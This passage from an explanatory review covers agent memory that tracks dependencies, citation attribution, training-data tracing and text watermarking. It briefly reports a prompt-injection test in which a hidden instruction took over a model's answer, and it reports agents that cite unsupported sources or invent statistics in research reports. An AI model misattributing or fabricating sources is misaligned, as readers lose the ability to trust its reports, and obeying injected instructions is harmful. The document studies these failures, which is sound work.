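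The program also withdraws a pass if the store contains a reference to a newer version of anything on the path, since a newer version may mean that something has changed. It never declares an object bad, so a mistaken link usually causes only an unnecessary check. A missing link, however, can leave an outdated pass in place.

In the normal design, the agent never sees the links. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when it sees the records behind each verdict. It made slightly fewer checks but had 55% more text to process. It also published 2.6% of the objects with a failure upstream, compared with 0.3% under the normal design. Harman's worry about clutter still applies here. The extra reasons took up almost no storage, but they were less useful to the agent than a plain statement that the verdict was unsettled.

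Saving the withdrawals permanently was also worse, at 2.0%. In later sessions, the writer found "unsettled" verdicts that had not appeared in any conversation, and then left more failed objects marked as passing. Tether avoids this by recomputing the withdrawals at each reading and leaving the stored records unchanged.

### The FALLOUT tests

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates long simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. A language model that was not given the hypothesis played the user. It pasted in records that stated the dependencies. In some cases it mentioned a failure at least five sessions later, sometimes while asking for something else. In others, the agent found the failure only through its own check.

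The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. Every memory drew on the same conversations, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played all the roles. The agent's instructions were to reuse what its memory had established and check only the rest.

| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
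| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects that had a failure upstream, compared with 844 with a memory of separate facts. The agent with Tether also made 37% fewer checks than one that checked everything. With the memory of separate facts, the agent did worse the further an object was from the failure, publishing 55% of the objects one step downstream and 71% of those three or more steps downstream.

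How Tether compares with the rival systems depends on how far the agent relied on them. A-Mem links notes on related subjects, and its retrieved notes named the failed object in over 99% of the affected cases. The agent rechecked most objects anyway, so the memory saved little work. Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things and marks a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it. A failure often concerns only one thing, and 56 of 240 failures left no fact about the failed object in Graphiti's memory. In a smaller test, the agent was told to publish whatever its memory showed as passing. It published 37% of the objects with an upstream failure when using A-Mem and 26% when using Graphiti. The figure for Tether was 12%, in a test that was harder for Tether for reasons explained below.

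Withdrawing every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether and needed no links, but the agent then rechecked nearly every unaffected object (0.99 checks each, against 0.15 with Tether). Giving the memory of separate facts a larger window helped less. Even when the writer and the agent could both see the entire store, the agent published 25% of the failing objects.

Tether causes some avoidable rechecking. It withdrew 9.6% of the passes that were still valid, always because a newer version of something existed. A successful recheck doesn't clear this trigger, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the older version.

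### When the links are missing

The figure of 0.3% comes from tests in which the user stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the verdict. People rarely do this. In another set of 20 worlds, the user sometimes stated the dependencies in a separate session.

| When the user stated the dependencies | Dependencies recorded | Objects published despite an upstream failure |
|---|---|---|
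| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Almost all the damage came from missing links. Where Tether had the complete chain, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects, and where a link was missing it published 40 of 81. Long chains are especially fragile. If each link has a probability p of being absent, a chain of d links is broken with this probability:

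```
1 − (1 − p)^d
```

If 10% of links are missing at random, a chain of three links is broken about 27% of the time. When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the links in the main test, the agent published 10.5% of the objects that had an upstream failure.

In the tests with separate sessions, A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at 2–3% because the agent checked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues accept that when links are incomplete, an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should still verify everything.

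The result also depends on which model writes the memory. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in both roles, the agent published 0.6% of the objects that had an upstream failure, but with the weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it published 30%. About half of those errors came from missing links and half from failures the writer never recorded.

A test with 24 real security advisories for Go libraries showed the second problem. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published 62% of the affected dependents if its memory stored separate facts, and none if it used Tether. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, as a range of version numbers, the writer usually missed which versions it covered. The agent then published about two thirds of the vulnerable versions themselves with either memory.

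Every dependency in FALLOUT appears somewhere as an explicit sentence, but the clinic page in the drug example may never mention the trial. Even a perfect writer would then have no sentence to record.

### Conclusions with more than one support

Tether's rule suits software, where a library fails if any of its parts fails. But many conclusions have several supports and can still hold if one is lost. If two separate trials show that a drug works, an error in one is a reason to re-examine the conclusion, but the other trial may be enough to support it.

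StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, handles this case. In its standard example, an agent remembers that the user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. review is possible, and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight, which contradicts the first memory, but doesn't mention the review.

StateGraph first collects pairs of memories that might be connected, using cues such as a shared task or the word "because." For each pair, it uses a model to assess whether the later conclusion would still hold if the earlier premise were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the conclusion would fail, the dependency is strict. If the conclusion would only become doubtful, or would still hold because of other existing support, the dependency is weak. If nothing would change, the two memories are only about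 the same subject, and StateGraph discards the link.

When a premise fails, StateGraph keeps a conclusion that still has independent support. Otherwise, it withdraws the conclusion if it depended strictly on the premise, and marks it as uncertain if it depended weakly. Doyle's program treats a belief with several reasons in a similar way, but it received those reasons from outside, while StateGraph has to infer them from conversation.

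The researchers wrote the 50 test cases themselves and compared StateGraph with their own reconstruction of an earlier system, CUPMem. They scored each system on finding the affected conclusions without flagging unaffected ones. StateGraph led by 6.9 percentage points for consequences one step away and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for CUPMem and 3,500 for simple retrieval. Fifty cases are too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere, but the growing lead is consistent with the idea that following links matters most for distant consequences.

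### Keeping the evidence and deciding what to store

Links between conclusions are of limited use if the original evidence is gone. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agent memory that saves the original conversation before a model derives any facts from it. Each fact links to the passage it came from, and details such as dates, amounts and names must match the source. A user can inspect a fact, correct it, or delete the evidence.

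In the drug example, this kind of check should catch a summary that changed "under 50" to "under 60." It might well miss one that left the limit out, since there would be no figure to compare. The saved trial report would at least let someone find the omission later. Joshi notes that the links don't show whether the source is true.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Eywa scored 90.19% on LoCoMo, which uses questions about long conversations to test how well a system recalls what people said. LoCoMo does not test whether the system would withdraw a conclusion after the evidence for it failed. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their survey's catalog that tests a complete chain of provenance.

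Summarizing can also remove the record of whether a memory was observed or inferred, so that an inference later reads like an observation. *When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which keeping observed, inferred and uncertain content separate, rather than writing memories as fluent prose, more than halved the rate at which wrong memories spoiled correct answers.

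A memory also needs a rule for what to store, especially when several agents report the same finding. GovMem, a system by Qi and colleagues, groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier message, so that they don't count as separate votes. It then looks for evidence against the claim, checks where the claim applies, and either stores it, rejects it or sends it to a person. In the synthetic test by Qi and colleagues, 59.7% of the claims stored because of repetition were false. GovMem reduced this share to 4.0% while still storing 96% of the valid claims.

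Real records from the researchers' own projects were harder. People judged 120 candidate memories, and Qi and colleagues compared several rules against those judgments.

| Rule | Unsafe share of what was stored | Valid claims stored automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send everything without independent support to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
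| Let GPT-5.5 decide | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

GovMem kept out most of the bad claims, but largely by referring decisions to people. A simpler rule, which sent every claim without independent support to a person, was about as safe and needed less human work. Both methods depend on identifying which observations are independent, so they too require a record of where each observation came from.

Qi and colleagues then took 133 potentially important memories from the public records of other coding agents. Two reviewers gave the same label to only 58.6% of them, mostly because they disagreed about whether to reject a doubtful claim or review it further. After settling their disagreements, they judged none of the 133 safe to store automatically. The eleven that had passed an automatic verification step were things like standard test messages, copied files and notes about a single debugging session.

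## Do an answer's citations show what shaped it?

A dependency memory can be used to trace only the links recorded in it, and the only links most people can see are the citations in a chatbot's answer. In the drug example, the second assistant could cite the clinic page after the sentence "the drug works in adults." A reader might infer that the page exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the assistant got the sentence from it. The first two can be true even if the assistant got the sentence from somewhere else.

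Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of these to check. AI agents sometimes make up web addresses, so in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the addresses in agents' research reports with a log of the pages the agents had retrieved, and discarded any address that wasn't in the log.

To check whether a cited page supports a claim, someone has to compare the two. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit called DeepTRACE, in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. The paper attributes part of the problem to retrieval software that ranks pages by how close their subject is to the claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can therefore return a paper that found no such effect. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions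 to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

Reading a cited page can't show whether it influenced an answer, because that depends on what happened when the model generated the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. For the summary that dropped the age limit, a search for support might find nothing in the trial report, while a search for influence should lead to the sentence about adults under 50. Conversely, if a model already learned a fact in training, a page it retrieves may support the fact without affecting the answer.

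### Removing a source and generating again

The direct way to measure influence is to remove a source, run the model again and compare the results. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the comparison can cover the whole range of answers it might have given. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define the influence of a document r on the answer to a question q, given a set of retrieved documents R, as:

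```
Influence(r) = D( p(answer | q, R)  ||  p(answer | q, R without r) )
```

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible answer, its probability with the document is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the document. D is the sum of the results, and it is zero if removing the document changes no probabilities.

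Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and removing a document changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is:

```
0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23
```

(Faizan and Alharthi use the same probabilities in an example but give the result as 0.092, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The most likely answer is "yes" with or without the document. Someone who saw only the printed answers would conclude that the document had no influence, although removing it quadrupled the probability of "no."

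Removal also understates influence when two sources say the same thing. The clinic page and the article both contain the sentence about adults. With invented probabilities, the second assistant might behave like this:

| Documents given to the assistant | Probability of answering that the drug works | Divergence from the answer with both |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic page and article | 0.95 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 0.94 | 0.001 |
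| Neither | 0.20 | 1.34 |

When two documents repeat the same evidence, a test that removes one at a time can show no effect from either, even though the assistant would probably not have given its answer without them. Counting the two as separate evidence would still overstate the support for the answer. Removing all the documents that descend from one evidence root together would avoid understating their influence, but this requires a record of which documents descend from which.

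### Removing sources at random

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random combinations of sources from the supplied text, usually treating each sentence as a source.

1. The software removes sentences at random, each with probability one half, and repeats this with new random selections.
2. Each time, the model calculates how probable its original answer would be with only the remaining sentences. It doesn't have to write a new answer.
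3. The software converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and is easier to predict with a simple formula.
4. It then fits a formula that predicts this value by adding up one weight for each sentence that is present. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, and the weights that remain are the influence scores.

In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, because only two of them had much effect on the answer. The number of removals needed depends mainly on how many sentences matter and grows only slowly with the length of the text. Even so, 32 removals take about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer once.

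With two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time and looking for sentences similar in meaning to the answer. In a security test, where the supplied text contained a hidden instruction that took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

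Random removal works better than one-at-a-time removal for the clinic page and the article, because both will be absent in about a quarter of the trials and each will get part of the credit. It works less well with many copies. Ten copies of a sentence will all be absent in only one trial in 1,024, so a set of 32 trials has about a 3% chance of including such a case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few trials to test its predictions.

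Statements that build on earlier ones are also hard to trace to a source. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find a source for the first sentence but none for the second, because the model derived the age from its own previous sentence.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

ProvenAI combines a removal test with a check of the citations. It gives each retrieved document one of four verdicts.

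| | Removing it changes the answer | Removing it changes the answer little |
|---|---|---|
| The answer cites it | Used | Cited without influence |
| The answer doesn't cite it | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi call the second verdict in the top row a "hallucinated citation," but the document exists and may well support the answer.

A test of the system used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from more than one document. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received ten passages for each question and could cite two. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly. Its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the documents the benchmark lists as supporting the answer. The model therefore often cited the right documents but gave an answer that the scoring program marked wrong.

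Neither figure measures influence. Testing ten documents takes eleven runs of the model instead of one, so Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test for the full set of questions. They report its results for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists. By the removal test, only one of the two had influenced the answer. Seven uncited documents counted as influential and one as having low influence. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer.

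These verdicts are less informative than they look. The software that ran the model didn't give access to the model's probabilities, so ProvenAI compares the printed answers instead. Changes in the words make up 80% of the influence score and changes in the citations the other 20%, so rewording the same conclusion counts as influence. The ten documents scored 0.97 on average out of a possible 1, so even the lowest must have scored at least 0.65. Removing the documents judged to have little influence therefore still changed the output a great deal, though less than removing the others did.

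ProvenAI's threshold for influence is also relative. It is normally the median score for the question, so about half the documents are marked as influential. In the example, eight of the ten passed only because several tied at the median. An answer that drew on one document could get a similar count to an answer that drew on nine. The four verdicts are useful for describing the gap between citation and influence, but ProvenAI's results don't show how common that gap is.

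### Citations that follow the wording

A model can also write a sentence first and then cite whichever passage looks closest to it. Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalization and published a test for it in 2025. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test with a smaller model and adds a control.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a question and five passages and had to end each sentence of its answer with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from one of these sentences to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited, left the cited passage in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon,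 the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

On three question sets with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one in seven, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. On a fourth set, with passages from other web pages, only 2.9% moved, so the rate depends heavily on the material.

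The control ran the model on the same passages without the planted words. In the main test, this restores the original text exactly, and the model cites the passage that had been altered 0% of the time. The control mattered more in a variant that planted words in a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases without the planted words and 79–90% with them, so the high rate after planting is not by itself evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

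Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, moved their citations about as often as the original model did. The third, R-Search, had somewhat higher rates on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points and found none. This makes sense because an agent that answers correctly gets the full reward for its answer even if it cites the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages and didn't let them search, so the results don't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources.

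The planted words also leave some doubt about what a moved citation means, because they put part of the claim in the cartoon summary. The model may then just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies. The safer conclusion is that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites. A citation that stays in place doesn't show that its source influenced the answer either, because nobody removed that source to test it.

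### How presentation shifts the credit

When several pages support the same fact, a model has to choose which to cite. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied this choice using real searches by an agent running GPT-5.4. They selected 113 pairs of pages in which both pages came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact. A person who checked the pairs without seeing the results confirmed 103 of them.

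They then had another model rewrite one page of each pair, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings and lists. Both versions had to preserve the facts and be similar in length. GPT-5.4 wrote its answer again from the same search history, with only the page's version or the order of the pair changed. In one case, both pages gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. The rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four as structured text, while the other page received citations every time.

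On average, the page received 0.50 more citations per answer when its text was structured. The total number of citations didn't rise, and the competing page didn't lose any, so the extra citations probably replaced citations of other sources. Answers were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the page at all, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Selvam and Ghosh also reformatted the prose version as a list, with one sentence per line, without changing a word. This seemed to help at first, but the effect reversed in a smaller repeat test. It is therefore unclear whether the extra citations came from the layout or from some change in the wording.

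Position in the search results had a much smaller effect on whether the agent cited a page than the gap in citation rates between positions. The agent cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 points, but search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two comparable pages, the higher position raised the citation rate by 7.9 points in the main test and made no difference in a second test with different pairs.

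Citations also vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 regenerated an answer from the same material, whether it cited a particular page changed 15% of the time. So anyone who removes a source and sees a citation disappear has to find out how often it would have disappeared anyway. ContextCite largely avoids this problem by comparing the probability of one fixed answer with different sources removed. A removal test on a commercial chatbot that shows only text, not probabilities, would have to repeat each condition many times.

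Selvam and Ghosh measured how much visible credit pages received, not how much they influenced the answer. The page that gained half a citation may have had the same effect on the answer in both versions. Their result still matters to anyone who uses citations as a record of dependence, because that record can change even when the evidence has not.

### Citations lost between agents

In the systems discussed so far, one model reads the sources and writes the answer. Deep research systems divide this work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. Each agent has to pass on both the claims and their citations, and can lose either.

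Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, in three open-source systems that ranked at the top of a public leaderboard. They sorted the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but only in passages that have no citations themselves.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had citations for the claim and left them all out.
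- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of them, but not enough to support the whole sentence.

Software then traced each badly cited sentence in a final report back to the agent that introduced the problem. Citation recall measures what share of the claims that need a citation are supported by the sources they cite.

| System | Citation recall | Share of the report's errors that began with the orchestrator |
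|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal numbers of its notes instead of the web pages behind them, so readers had nothing to look up. The orchestrator in TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

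Agents that worked on one document at a time were the most reliable. When AI-Q's searcher copied extracts from single pages, only 3.8% of the extracts lost important context. Its researcher, which combined several pages, made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. Many of these mistakes never reached the final report, so most of the errors that readers see come from the orchestrator.

This suggested two simple changes to AI-Q: giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and instructing it not to use information without citations. In a test with 50 requests, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without reducing the quality of the reports. The share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

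A language model judged the errors and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the shares are approximate. The method finds passages in an agent's input that could justify a sentence, but it doesn't test their influence by removing them and checking whether the sentence changes.

### Looking for sources in the training data

Removing a retrieved page takes one more run of the model, but removing a page from the training data means training the model again. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that use less computation to find out what a model learned from.

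One method is to search the training data for the answer's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. To make this fast, it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up part of an answer finds where it would fall in this order, and one of the two neighboring entries must contain the longest match.

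OLMoTrace finds the longest word sequences that appear in both the answer and the model's training data. It keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. The results can help users check facts. When an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace displayed pages with the same words, so a user could see where those pages came from.

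Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The Space Needle sentence appears in several documents, and the model would probably have written it even if any one of them had been missing. A page can also contain the same words while denying the claim. The method requires the full training data, which most commercial developers don't publish.

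*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that even OLMoTrace's matches can mislead, because the tool merges overlapping matches before highlighting them. If one document contains the first eight words of a sentence and another contains the last eight, the tool can highlight the whole sentence even though no document contains it.

Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. The answers shared little text with the training data, and most of the overlap was in the reasoning around the judgment. Text matching was therefore least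 informative about the judgment itself, which is the part a reader would most want to trace.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions try to estimate the effect of removing a training document without training the model again. For a training example z and an answer a, the basic formula is:

```
influence of z on a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

L measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) describes which changes to the model's parameters would make it predict z better or worse, and ∇L(a) describes the same for the answer. If similar changes improve both predictions, learning from z probably made the answer more likely. H describes how the prediction error curves around the model's final parameters, which is needed to estimate how far removing z would move them.

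The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, which is rarely true of large language models. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use approximations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies which found that the resulting scores can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing the data or changing its weight.

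Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right training data. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained certain facts or grammatical patterns. If a model didn't learn a fact without those sentences, they must have helped to teach it to the original model, so an influence function should rank them highly.

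The results were good for some grammatical patterns. For sentences such as "there are few cars," up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, a training sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. The best hit rate was 35% for models trained on a collection of openly licensed text and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia.

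With one leading approximation and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two parts. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These aren't necessarily errors, because a model that has often read the word "Paris" is more likely to produce it. A sentence that never mentions France could therefore have some influence on the answer to a question about France's capital, but it would give a reader no evidence for the fact.

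The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts for which its data offered enough material. When it was retrained without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and without many that mentioned just one, it lost only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some unusual wordings, and a model can guess some facts from related ones. Removal even improved a few answers. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, a model could stop naming it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

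OLMo's training data is about 800 times larger than the largest set in this experiment, so the results might differ at that scale. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the gap between the most influential examples and those that state the fact narrows as models grow, but it doesn't disappear. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

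### Ideas that leave no matching words

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence scores could lead to unfair payments to the people whose work trained a model. Credit for ideas is even harder to assign. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider a researcher who drafts a paper with ChatGPT and unknowingly repeats an insight from an obscure 1975 paper. Even if the researcher disclosed the use of AI and didn't intend to deceive anyone, the 1975 paper's author gets no credit. Earp and colleagues argue that existing plagiarism rules don't deal with this kind of harm.

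If ChatGPT had copied a paragraph, someone with access to the training data could search for the words, but an idea can be completely reworded, which may leave no matching words to find. Recognizing the connection is difficult even when the source is provided. *GenProve* asked models to link each sentence of an answer to sentences in a few supplied documents and to label each link as quotation, compression or inference. Most of the models did reasonably well on quotations but much worse on inferences, where the answer draws a conclusion that the source doesn't state. Someone looking for the 1975 paper would have to recognize that kind of connection among billions of documents.

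A removal test could miss the paper's influence too. If later textbooks explain the same idea, the model could learn it from them, and retraining it without the 1975 paper might change nothing. Similar ideas can also arise independently, so finding an earlier paper with the same insight doesn't prove that the model's version came from it.

Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't settle who deserves credit for an idea. If the model learned the idea from a textbook, the measure would correctly identify the textbook. Scholars give credit to whoever published the idea first, and to find that person, someone would have to trace the textbook's own sources.

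## How is machine-made content marked?

Finding an answer's sources afterwards is slow and often inconclusive. A mark of synthetic origin is a simpler record, because the provider usually adds it while its system produces the content. Most marks record only that a particular company's system was involved.

| Method | What a positive result means | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | One provider's model probably chose many of the words | The key holder, and anyone it gives access to a detector |
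| Image or audio watermark | One provider's tools probably made or processed the file | Anyone, if the provider offers a public checker |
| Signed metadata | The signer made these statements about this exact file | Anyone with suitable software |
| Provider's log | The provider's system produced matching content | The provider |
| Visible label | Somebody stated that AI was involved | Anyone |
| AI-text detector (needs no mark) | The text resembles machine writing | Anyone with the software |

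### Green lists

A text watermark usually lies in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method that works on tokens, which a model produces one at a time.

1. Before each new token, software combines the previous token with a secret key to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The same key and previous token always give the same split.
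3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's scores for the green tokens. The model then picks a token at random according to the adjusted probabilities.
4. To check a text later, a detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. It needs the text and the key but not the model.

A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens and G the number of green ones, the detector calculates how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

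```
z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))
```

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, where chance would give 100:

```
z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24
```

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so this text counts as watermarked. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass that threshold. A shorter text with the same proportion of green tokens, 39 out of 60, has a z of only 2.32 and falls below the threshold.

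The calculation treats each token as independent, which is wrong for repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack," a biography that repeats the name would contain many green tokens even without a watermark. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair once.

The simplest version of the method bans red tokens completely, which can prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack." Adding δ instead makes green tokens more likely while still allowing red ones. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely, the probability of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. A red token that had a probability of 99% still has a probability of about 93%.

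In a test with OPT-1.3B, a small model, 200-token passages contained about 160 green tokens on average. The detector caught 98.4% of these passages at the threshold of 4.

### SynthID-Text's tournaments

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's watermark, SynthID-Text. It changes how software picks a token from the model's probabilities, but leaves the scores that produce those probabilities unchanged.

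1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens, four in the published experiments, to produce a random seed.
2. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities. A tournament of three rounds starts with eight candidates, and a likely token may appear among them several times.
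4. Candidates meet in random pairs. A candidate with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0, and chance settles ties. The overall winner becomes the next token.

The detector works out the same 0s and 1s for each token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text should average higher.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example sentence "The weather today was cold and…" Suppose the next word is "overcast" or "grey," each with probability 0.5, and the tournament has one round. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey," so its probability rises to 0.75. After different preceding words, the digits may be reversed, which lowers its probability to 0.25. Its average probability over all possible seeds is still 0.5, so Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary.

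The strength of the signal depends on how often the two candidates differ. If they are the same token, the winner's digit averages ½. If they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so its digit averages ¾:

```
average digit = ½ × P(same token) + ¾ × P(different tokens)

two words at 0.5 each:   ½ × 0.50 + ¾ × 0.50 = 0.625
one word at 0.99:        ½ × 0.98 + ¾ × 0.02 = 0.505
```

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds add less to the signal. Allowing more than two candidates per match strengthens the watermark but also changes the average probabilities of words and can lower the quality of the text.

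Google compared user ratings on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from the non-distortionary setting. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran this comparison itself and published only aggregate results. They also note that repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike when the key is fixed, a side effect that people reading a single answer wouldn't see.

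### Why code and quotations carry little signal

Neither method can add much of a watermark when the next token is nearly certain. A model quoting a famous sentence has to use that sentence's words, and Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one good continuation. Most of the watermarked passages that the green-list detector missed were predictable in this way, and often the model had memorized them from human writing.

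Nemecek and colleagues used the public version of SynthID-Text to compare watermark detection in prose and code. Two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems with and without the watermark. When set to flag 1% of unmarked prose texts, the detector found 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400.

The comparison between prose and code used the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a useless detector. The results were 0.78 and 0.82 for prose, but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Many were also very short.

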